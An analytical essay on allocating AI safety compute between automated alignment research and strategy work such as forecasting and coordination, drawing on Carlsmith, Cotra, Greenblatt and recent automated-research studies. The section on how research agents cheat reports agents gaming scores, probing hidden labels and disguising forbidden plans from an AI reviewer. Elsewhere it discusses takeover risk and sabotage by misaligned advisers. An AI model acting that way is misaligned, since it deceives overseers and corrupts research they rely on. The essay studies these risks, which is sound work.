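The premise is partly true by definition, since one can always say that a method nobody adopted was not cheap enough. It is more useful to ask how far technical research alone can raise uptake. With the earlier values of 0.8 for A and 0.3 for U, the chance of a good outcome, P, is 0.24. If a cheaper method raised U to 0.9 without any persuasion, P would rise to 0.72, and further improvements in uptake could add at most 0.08. If the method raised U only to 0.5, P would be 0.40, and further improvements in uptake could add up to another 0.40. The case for giving strategy work almost no compute therefore depends on expecting something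 like the first result.

### Leaving strategic questions to later AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an argument for leaving other problems until after alignment, though they reject much of it. The argument is that if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other problem will matter, and if it is aligned, people can use it to solve the other problems. On this view, alignment is the only thing to prepare for now.

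They agree that waiting is sometimes right. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, searching for drug candidates by hand today helps only until then, because AI will soon do far more of the same work. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in the period of rapid progress.

Cotra's account of crunch time gives another argument for delaying strategy work. She warned in October 2025 that AI might be weak at negotiation, policy design and moral philosophy when crunch time began, because developers find it easier to train AI on tasks with quick and clear feedback. But by then AI would be very good at AI research, and people could direct it to improve those weaker skills. An hour of AI strategy work might therefore achieve much more later. Cotra still suggests that people specialize now in work that takes a long time or that AI will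 be slow to learn.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why waiting can fail. Some dangers arrive before the AI that could deal with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a later superintelligence would not help if the group controlled it. Some opportunities also close early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. Treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. The people in office when superintelligence arrives may have taken their posts years earlier.

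Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them, so both could gain by promising to share before the race is decided. Once it is decided, the winner would have no reason to make such a promise.

Preparation can also affect when AI advice arrives and who gets to use it. Procurement rules or privacy concerns might prevent officials from using the best systems when they make decisions, and officials may not trust those systems. Collecting the right data early could make AI useful for a particular problem sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even a few months' head start could be very valuable when progress is so fast. Countries could also postpone a problem, for example by agreeing not to send settlement probes beyond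 the Solar System until they have had time to use superintelligence to think about how to govern space.

An advocate of alignment first could accept most of this and still object that it has little bearing on how to divide compute. Much of the early work consists of people negotiating treaties, changing procurement rules and choosing leaders. If AI is not yet much help with these tasks, a funder could pay people to do them and spend its compute on alignment. The objection seems right for some of the examples, but it is less convincing for forecasting tools and policy advisers, which run on compute and which MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to start building and using now.

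A deeper problem with the argument for waiting is that it covers both aligned and misaligned superintelligence but takes the odds of each as given. Strategy work can change those odds by giving alignment researchers more time. The decision about whether to build the next system before alignment is ready cannot wait for an aligned superintelligence, because it partly determines whether there will be one.

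The same is true of the decision to rely on AI in the first place. Redwood Research notes that a leading developer will have to decide how much of its lead time to use making the handoff safer and how much to leave for the AI systems afterwards. The developer will probably have to guess. Redwood Research suggests that if AI systems are trustworthy on everything except strategic choices, people might keep making those choices until later systems can take over. Someone would still need to do strategy work before the handoff. After it, the AI systems would need both alignment in the narrow sense of not scheming and good judgment on questions with little or no feedback.

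### The view that people must solve alignment first

All four premises assume that AI labor can do much of the work of solving alignment. Some people think AI labor will be useless or unsafe for this until humans have made radical progress themselves. Carlsmith cites Leahy and colleagues (2024), who call the usual plan an "ordering error" because people need alignment before they can safely use AI to get it. In a more demanding version of this view, ordinary human researchers won't manage it either unless they first become smarter or hand over to smarter people, for instance through brain-computer interfaces or whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer). That would probably require a long pause in AI development. Based on a statement from early 2024, Carlsmith understands this to be roughly the view of the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute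 (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment. They say an AI able to solve it would have to be smarter than humanity's geniuses, and nobody could trust such an AI before solving alignment. The Alignment Forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes this argument and replies that people don't need an AI that clever, only agents they can trust with machine learning research tasks that take about a year.

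This disagreement is partly about what the problem is like. *Why I don’t believe Superalignment will work* says that optimists see the problem as like shoveling sand, which anyone can finish with enough labor, and argues that if there is bedrock underneath, no amount of human-level AI labor will help. It still allows that AI could help with subproblems such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us?* suggests that AI can do the work only if people could already have done it without AI. Carlsmith thinks that people might well be able to build a trustworthy AI researcher and solve the rest with its help, even if they couldn't solve the whole problem alone.

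Carlsmith and the skeptics also disagree about whether there will be time to use an automated alignment researcher. His plan works best in what he calls a "sweet spot," where AI systems can greatly improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity. He admits that there may be no such range, or that developers may pass through it too quickly for it to matter. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that companies would be betting on an untried technique to solve a problem of unknown difficulty. Carlsmith replies that a long pause and rapid brain emulation are no safer bets, so it would be foolish to give up on AI labor before seriously trying to use it.

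If the skeptics are right that A is close to zero and AI labor can't raise it, the outcome depends almost entirely on R, the chance that developers hold back when they have no aligned alternative. Any compute that can improve restraint should then be used for that. People who think alignment is far harder than Carlsmith does therefore have reason to give automated alignment research less compute.

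Soares adds another reason in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Most research that helps people point an AI at a goal probably also helps them make AI more capable, and the capability gains are likely to come much sooner. Extra alignment research could therefore shorten the time available to finish it. Carlsmith thinks this effect is probably small because companies already put enormous resources into capabilities.

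The skeptics' view supports only some AI strategy work, however. Cotra's point about sabotage still holds, so AI systems that people can't trust with alignment might also give bad advice about a pause. The safest uses of compute would be tasks whose results people can check, such as designing ways to verify an agreement. Carlsmith argues that alignment experiments would also remain useful as a source of evidence that the problem is this hard. That evidence could help persuade companies and governments to stop.

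## The argument that forecasting and coordination decide whether alignment is used

An alignment method reduces risk only if the companies building the most powerful AI systems use it. The case for giving strategy work a substantial share of the compute adds four claims. Companies are more likely to fail because they put too little labor into safety than because alignment is too hard. If the alignment tax is high, companies in a race will not adopt a method that the leader has found. The time available for alignment research depends on political will, meaning how much delay and expense governments and companies will accept for safety. AI systems that forecast, analyze and negotiate can increase that will or make new agreements possible.

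Someone could accept every claim but the last and still give strategy work no compute, because AI labor might not be able to improve either uptake (U in the model) or restraint (R).

### How much labor companies will put into safety

Cotra thinks companies' safety plans are most likely to fail because too little labor goes to safety, perhaps 100 of 100,000 AI workers. She thinks the main cause would be competition. She told 80,000 Hours that large companies struggle to change course suddenly. She would rather they gradually raised safety's share of their internal AI use as models improve, so that the final jump isn't huge.

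Wiblin had expected Cotra to say that failure would come instead from alignment turning out to be incredibly hard. She thought this was possible but less likely. She is fairly optimistic that control techniques can get useful work out of AI systems that may be misaligned while limiting the harm they can do, at least while those systems are not vastly smarter than people.

If 100 workers fail to align the next system, it may be difficult to tell whether the problem was too hard or the company assigned too few workers. Cotra's numbers are also only a guess about how companies will behave under pressure they have not yet faced.

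Wiblin suggested that the law could require companies to put most of their compute into safety, or that the companies could agree to each commit half of their compute, so that none lost its relative position. Cotra expected such an agreement to face antitrust problems. A legal requirement would need a definition of safety research, and perhaps auditors to ask every team leader what the team was working on. She said regulators currently lack the technical depth for that. AI systems could plausibly help with strategy work such as drafting an antitrust exemption, or a definition of safety research that companies can't easily game.

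A larger safety budget could bring a large gain. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that A (the chance that a working method exists in time) is proportional to alignment labor raised to the power 0.3. Moving 25 of the 100 workers from alignment to strategy lowers A by about 8 percent. If those 25 persuade the company to expand its safety workforce to 1,000, with a quarter still on strategy, A ends up 83 percent higher than if all 100 had stayed on alignment. Counting only the effect on A, the move is worthwhile if the chance of persuading the company is at least 9 percent.

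This works only if A starts low enough to rise that much, and the exponent is a guess. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to persuade anyone, which could be most of crunch time. But a workforce of 1,000 would be only 1 percent of the company's labor, so the 25 would not be asking for anything extreme. The main doubt is whether AI analysts have even a 9 percent chance of changing the minds of executives who already know about both the risk and their competitors.

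### When a method is too expensive for competitors

Suppose the leading company finds an alignment method that works but adds several months to development. Its own systems may then be safe, but a competitor that skips the method could overtake it and build a misaligned superintelligence. The leader has roughly four ways to prevent this:

- **Give the method away.** This works if the leader can make the method cheap enough that competitors want it.
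- **Stay ahead.** The leader's aligned AI systems could advance so quickly that competitors no longer pose a threat. The higher the tax, the harder this is, because only the leader is paying it.
- **Get governments involved.** They could require every developer to use the method, or bar the others from building such systems.
- **Sabotage competitors,** for example by hacking them.

A method with a low alignment tax could spread without a treaty or a regulator, so the argument for strategy work depends partly on the tax staying high. If the tax stays high, giving the method to other developers achieves little, and a developer that uses it will find it harder to stay ahead. The remaining options are government action and sabotage, and sabotage could start a conflict.

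Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about regulation within a single country. Private companies often fail to solve coordination problems on their own, and solving them is one of the main purposes of a state. He would make it illegal for a developer to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards, and he thinks its safety case should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. If the same alignment tax applied to every American company, none would lose ground to another because of it. They could still lose ground to companies abroad, because no world government exists to impose the same rule on everyone. Carlsmith doubts that a world government would be desirable, even if it reduced the risk from AI.

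Countries may still have reason to hold back voluntarily. People often compare the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other side does. Carlsmith argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other. In his example, described earlier, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if a country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

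A short calculation shows what the country would have to believe to wait. Give extinction a value of 0, a future led by the country a value of 1, and a future led by its rival a value of v. Assume that if both wait, the result is halfway between the two futures, or (1 + v)/2. If the rival waits, then

- rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + v)/2

Waiting is better if v is more than about 0.11. The country could think a future led by its rival was only an eighth as good as one it led itself and still prefer to wait. If the rival rushes, waiting is worth only 0.4v, so the country should rush too.

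Now suppose the country's government thinks each risk is a tenth as large, at 5 percent, 6 percent and 1 percent. Waiting is then better only if v is above 0.92. A government that strongly disliked its rival would rush even if it knew the rival would wait, and might not want an agreement. The actual danger could be the same in both cases, even though the government's estimate differs.

This is a good reason to think forecasting can affect restraint. If the risk is high, a credible forecast could persuade a government that would otherwise rush regardless to wait if its rival does. But an accurate forecast of low risk would do the opposite, as would alignment research that reduced the danger of rushing to about 5 percent. Even a government that took the high estimate seriously would need some assurance that its rival would wait. Carlsmith warns that pessimism about this can be self-fulfilling,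 since a country that assumes its rival will rush has reason to rush first.

### How political will limits the time for alignment research

A company that is ahead can slow down and use its lead to work on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." The company can do this without anyone's permission, but it gains only as much time as it is ahead. A company can also drop out of the race and put more of its resources into safety research that it can share. The companies still in the race would remain dangerous, though they might use some of that research. Other developers must slow down too if safety work is to get more time than the leader's lead provides.

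In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, describes five situations, each with less political will than the last.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with extensive investment |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
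| D | A small team inside a company that gives it little support | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Plan A gives researchers at least 13 times as long as Plan C. Greenblatt estimates that the risk of AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. These numbers are one researcher's judgments, and the extra time explains only part of the difference, because a world willing to carry out Plan A would also invest far more in safety.

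After weighing how likely each situation is, Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, though an advocate of strategy work might take these estimates as a reason to concentrate on moving the world from Plan E toward Plan A. *Ten people on the inside*, an online discussion, describes a case much like Plan D, in which a company talks about AI risk but doesn't take scheming seriously. It similarly warns against planning mostly for a responsible developer with a large lead.

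Even so, strategy work is still useful under Plans C and D. Under Plan C, executives must decide to use their lead for safety, and under Plan D, the small team would gain a great deal by persuading them to do so. Greenblatt stresses the role of company staff and leaders, so AI analysis may be most useful to a few executives rather than to the governments that Plans A and B depend on.

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, gives the most detailed account of Plan A. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 so that companies in several countries can develop it slowly and openly. The AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't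 listen.

Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, for people alive today, delaying superintelligence by more than a few years would usually do more harm than good, because people keep dying of causes that a safe superintelligence might prevent. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. If superintelligence would eliminate both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

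The value of delay therefore depends on how much safer AI becomes during it. A year's delay in which nobody did alignment research would usually have these costs and little benefit. This makes alignment research and the strategy work that gives it more time look like complements, which would be a reason not to leave either with too little compute. The argument applies less to people who want to use a pause to enhance human intelligence, since they don't expect ordinary alignment research to succeed.

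Restraint can also do harm in other ways. Carlsmith mainly worries that an international regime would concentrate power over AI, or that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian countries. A badly designed slowdown might also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer. He also disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to more or less abandon technical work in favor of restraint.

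### How AI analysis could change decisions

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought describe several kinds of AI tools that could help, including "epistemic" tools, which people can use to work out what is true and what is coming. Good forecasts of new technologies would give people time to prepare. If both sides of a dispute trusted a forecasting system with a strong record, it could also bring their expectations closer together. In the example with two countries, each government would learn that rushing is dangerous and know that its rival had seen the same estimate. Cooperation can also break down because someone trusted the wrong source, and AI fact-checkers could help prevent this.

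Coordination tools help groups reach agreements and keep them. Negotiators often miss the best deal because they are short of time, there are many parties, or nobody wants to reveal private information. AI systems could examine many possible agreements and work out how different coalitions would react to each. Sometimes every party likes an agreement but none signs it, because they don't trust one another to comply. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI systems could act as arms inspectors that everyone trusts not to leak sensitive information. Such an inspector might examine a rival's data center and report only whether the rival is keeping the agreement.

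Carlsmith's account of restraint suggests that such an agreement would need a lot of analysis. The agreement has to stop dangerous development while letting alignment research and harmless uses of AI continue, and it needs a way to approve the next step once developers have shown that it is safe. He favors rules that apply again at each new level of capability, rather than a single pause, with standards that people can adjust if unapproved projects start to catch up. AI workers could draft many versions of these rules and look for loopholes in each.

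People can test a verification method by having one group of AI workers design a way to detect hidden training runs while another group tries to hide one. Frontier AI also depends on large numbers of chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors could count the chips.

Better algorithms could make chip monitoring less effective. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter worried that researchers might find a way to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another asked how a deal would survive if the US and Chinese governments both knew of such an algorithm and each could run it secretly. Chip monitoring would be little help then, and each government would have to refuse to run the algorithm even though its rival might be running it. That requires a much stronger belief in the danger than agreeing to inspections does.

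### Whether leaders would act on the analysis

The argument for strategy work is weakest on political will. Carlsmith calls political will the first and most central bottleneck to serious restraint. He thinks AI labor is probably harder to apply to restraint than to alignment, because restraint depends on the interests and decisions of people and institutions. Adding AI workers lets a lab run more alignment experiments, but legislation still needs the votes of members of Congress.

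How much analysis could help depends on why leaders are racing. A government that underestimates the danger might change its mind after seeing a good forecast. An executive who believes in the danger but expects competitors to keep racing doesn't need another forecast of catastrophe, but might sign an agreement that inspectors could enforce. Neither a forecast nor an agreement would do much to sway a leader who wanted power badly enough to accept the risk. Cotra also raised this possibility, suggesting that some companies might prefer to use their AI labor to build an enormous lead and gain the power that came with it.

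Strategic analysis sometimes reaches powerful people. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, was written by people, not AI systems, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. This is evidence that it got his attention, but not that it changed a decision. In July 2026, Axios listed obstacles to the group's new plan, among them a gridlocked Congress, global competition, tensions with China and a Trump administration that had only recently become receptive to the idea of AI safety. More accurate forecasts would not remove most of these obstacles.

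Even in the AI Futures Project's own story, the US government changes its mind because of events, not analysis. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains that a series of alarming events convinces the government that the situation is spiraling out of control. Meanwhile, analysts insist that China will carry on if the United States slows down alone. Their reasonable advice makes acting alone look pointless until the two countries can agree.

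If political will comes from events, strategy work could still prepare for them. Carlsmith thinks political will might change dramatically as AI begins to transform people's lives, and he borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Soares of how much determined governments can do. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilized 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. A government suddenly willing to make that kind of effort on AI would need a workable agreement quickly. Writing one in advance would not require AI systems to persuade anybody, but the work would be wasted if political will never developed.

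Alarm might also lead to a policy the analysts did not want. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians don't connect AI with competition against China and would find talk of superintelligence absurd. The reader thought that if voters became frightened of AI companies, the government might take the companies over. A forecast could therefore convince politicians of the danger without leading them to negotiate with China.

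Someone also has to adopt the tools. Forethought expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organizations. In each, a particular person or group would have to risk their reputation to get a new tool accepted, so the tool has to serve their interests as well as the organization's. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that adoption will become a larger part of the problem over time. Once AI can do most of the research and engineering, anyone with enough compute will be able to build strong tools quickly, and the hard part will be getting people to trust the right ones.

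Distrust could limit how much compute is useful for strategy work. If a minister doesn't trust an AI forecaster, doubling its compute may make it more accurate without making the minister more likely to listen. Using a small amount of compute to build a public record of its forecasts might help more. Some other work, such as finding an official who will champion the tool, takes people and time but hardly any compute.

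Another worry is that other people will build the tools anyway. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Forethought concedes that market forces may outweigh early investment, or that later AI may make the same tools very easy to build. It answers that even a brief head start could matter at a crucial moment, and that investors can choose applications the market neglects. Companies have commercial reasons to buy good forecasts, but far fewer customers will pay for a way to check that China has not hidden a data center, so safety compute would probably add more to verification.

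### When other people use the same tools

Forethought calls tools for forecasting, scenario planning and political analysis "double-edged swords." They could help people scheme to benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. If forecasts keep improving with more compute, the richest users will get the best ones and could use them to outmaneuver everyone else. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small clique gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments are especially risky, because they could make extortion threats credible or let people lock in a bad decision before they were wise enough to know better.

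Inside a company, the side that wants to go faster would have the same tools as the safety team and much more labor. In Cotra's example, 99,900 of the 100,000 workers don't work on safety. If 1 percent of them wrote analyses in favor of racing, they would outnumber the safety workers by about ten to one. A safety team is unlikely to win by writing persuasive memos. It has a better chance with work whose quality doesn't depend on volume, such as forecasts that events have already tested or an inspection method that others have tried and failed to beat.

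Persuasiveness can also be a problem when nobody intends it. *AI for AI for Epistemics* points out that people are poor judges of whether a conceptual argument has clarified something or merely satisfied them. A system trained on their approval could therefore learn to persuade more than to inform. If it won people's trust early, it might keep recommending itself after better systems existed.

A rival having the same tool can be good or bad, depending on what the tool reveals. Two governments that both see a credible estimate of a shared danger have more reason to wait. A forecast of which of them will win could have the opposite effect, because it might rule out the early deal that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which each country settles for a guaranteed 20 percent share. If an AI forecaster raised its estimate of one country's chance of winning from 20 to 90 percent, that country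 would demand far more, and its rival might refuse.

Forethought's best guess is that tools for strategic awareness would do more good than harm, especially if many people had access to them, but it says this judgment is worth revisiting. It also wants outsiders to be able to audit the systems people rely on. The organizations with the most compute may not have the best incentives, so *AI for AI for Epistemics* suggests that smaller groups with better incentives could test the tools and publish the results. Testing could take fewer resources than building the tools from scratch, so a funder could support it even if strategy work got only a small share of the compute.

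## What automated alignment research has achieved

The argument for spending most safety compute on alignment research depends on how much that research raises A, the chance that a working alignment method exists in time. Nobody can measure A directly, but researchers have measured how well AI systems do particular alignment research tasks and what the work costs.

The categories in *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) help in interpreting the results. Empirical research means designing and running experiments, given some idea of what to aim for. Conceptual research means using theory and judgment to work out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by producing better training data. Cotton-Barratt wants people to track the three separately, partly because a subtly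 misaligned AI worker could do more damage in some than in others. He considers empirical research the most obvious fit for today's AI systems.

Much of what AI systems do for alignment researchers is routine. *Alignment is not solved* reports that people at Anthropic wrote most of their research code by hand at the beginning of 2025, and that over the year Claude took over almost all of it, along with most of the reading of transcripts. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern," which it defined as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction," including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

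In two studies from 2026, fellows and staff at Anthropic gave AI agents more freedom by setting a problem and a way to score the results, then leaving the agents to find a method.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

If AI systems become smarter than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Researchers study a small version of this problem through weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The stronger model might just copy its supervisor's mistakes, or it might use the imperfect supervision to bring out abilities it already has.

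A measure called "performance gap recovered," or PGR, shows how far it gets:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 percent and the best possible score is 80 percent, the PGR is 0.75. A student that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

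In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a task in which models predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The student had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

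Two people working seven eight-hour days would have cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its later study, so they would not have been much cheaper than the agents. The agents got much further for similar money, although they were free to invent methods while the two researchers were tuning old ones.

The agents needed a little direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as trying interpretability tools. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. But when the researchers gave more detailed instructions, prescribing a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing, the agents did worse than when the agents could run a small experiment first and drop the idea if it failed.

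The methods did not always work on other tasks. The researchers applied two of the best to judging whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. One reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

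Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's own judgments well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

These later tests are a better guide to the methods' value than the 0.97 result, because agents on the chat task could submit unlimited predictions and see the score each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Anthropic spent $18,000 and got at least one method that works on several tasks with small models, but no measurable improvement in a commercial model.

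### Fixing ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider set of ten targets, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). Each had three to five public benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research and testing training methods on a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

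Methods were scored on what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result they closed, using a geometric mean across the benchmarks. A method therefore had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

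Some of the credit belongs to the people who chose the benchmarks. When agents worked against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalize.

The improvements probably came with some loss of capability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but with so few test questions they could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and for five of the failures they fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten cases looks more like an alignment tax large enough to deter a developer.

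Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20 percent.

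That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers submitted one idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents revised theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The difference on deception is considerably smaller when each side's best method is compared, since Anthropic reports that Claude's top method did 20 percent better than the top human proposal. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and improved every benchmark, though a day of debugging might have rescued some of those ideas.

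The paper version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, has a more modest title and describes the human ideas as "one-shot." Both versions present the result as evidence for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

In a second test, agents started from a researcher's proposal in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. Every agent had read the published research on its problem, and many stayed close to it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used one published technique. The result therefore doesn't show that human ideas were useless, and it may not extend to problems that people have hardly studied.

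### A weaker model training a stronger one

The open models in these experiments are far smaller than the systems developers worry about, so Chen and colleagues ran an early test on a frontier model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method.

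In about 60 hours, the automated system tried more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65 percent of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72 percent. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, while the training of Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

In Cotton-Barratt's terms this is direct alignment work. Of the results in these studies, it comes closest to the step that automated alignment plans depend on, where each generation of AI helps align the next, but it still falls short. Both percentages come from Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior in another, and Sonnet 5 chose its data to do well on Petri. Anthropic's own training also had to prevent many kinds of bad behavior beyond these ten. Nobody has checked whether the improvement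 would survive the long reinforcement learning (training by reward) that commercial models go through.

If the result holds up, it also matters for adoption, because alignment training that needs a few thousand examples and a weekend of an AI system's time costs very little and causes very little delay. But companies are harder to persuade to adopt methods against hidden objectives, and an inexpensive fix for these ten failures is little evidence about whether they would.

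### How research agents cheat

Agents in both studies sometimes raised their scores without doing the research. In the weak-to-strong study, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. Agents also learned correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified these entries, but had predicted none of the tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours.

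In the ten-failure study, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Twenty-six of these involved resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by luck. Ten involved building training data that imitated the benchmark, and eight involved trying to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer that approved methods. A few attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a reported result.

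The 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, relied heavily on agents writing down what they were doing. Because they did, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models may be less open. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current research agents are not good enough at pinpointing this kind of cheating. For now, a developer that runs more agents also needs more people to check them, or has to accept less reliable results.

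Careful design can help prevent cheating. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wrote their instructions and tasks to discourage it and kept the final test data away from the model they were studying. Their auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the newest models.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

TasteVal mainly tests how well AI systems decide what experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. This matters for the budget because experiments use chips, and a researcher who chooses better experiments needs to run fewer. The benchmark has eight tasks typical of AI research, such as selecting training data or protecting a model from adversarial prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words and a separate coding agent carries it out, so programming skill has little effect on the comparison. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for 40 hours. The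 baseline for each task is the best attempt by a human expert, from a pool of 24, working under the same conditions.

The main result is a "compute multiplier," the number of chip-hours an expert needs to reach a certain score divided by the number the model needs. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

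The quality of the final result has grown much more slowly. Progress measured by the score at the end of the run, regardless of compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have improved mostly by reaching good results sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas and found none with a major component that was missing from the published literature. The human experts produced none either, so the limit of 40 chip-hours may be part of the reason. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see how much the result varied by chance, whereas the experts with the strongest attempts measured this variation at the start and ignored any smaller improvement. Without repeated experiments, an alignment researcher could easily mistake chance variation between training runs for an improvement in safety.

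Only part of the multiplier is a gain for safety. Most of the listed tasks are ordinary work on building better models, and an AI system that saves compute on alignment experiments will probably save it on capabilities experiments too. TasteVal shows that safety researchers can do more with their compute than they could a year ago, but not that alignment research is catching up with capabilities research.

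The multiplier also depends on models having a score to work with. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the data that models normally use to check their progress in a variant with four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for the drop to be statistically significant, and the human experts never tried the harder version. Both models built their own measures instead. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden test would be. The older Opus 4.5 mostly reused parts of its own training data, and the scores it gave itself often predicted the real ones poorly.

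### Research that nobody can score

Unlike the hidden-score tasks, conceptual alignment research often has no correct score. Carlsmith expects it to be harder to automate because people can't rely on experiments or mathematics to check it.

Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how people check the work, not by how deep the thinking is. He points out that Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough but would not count, because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. An argument about what a superintelligence would do when nobody could stop it probably would count.

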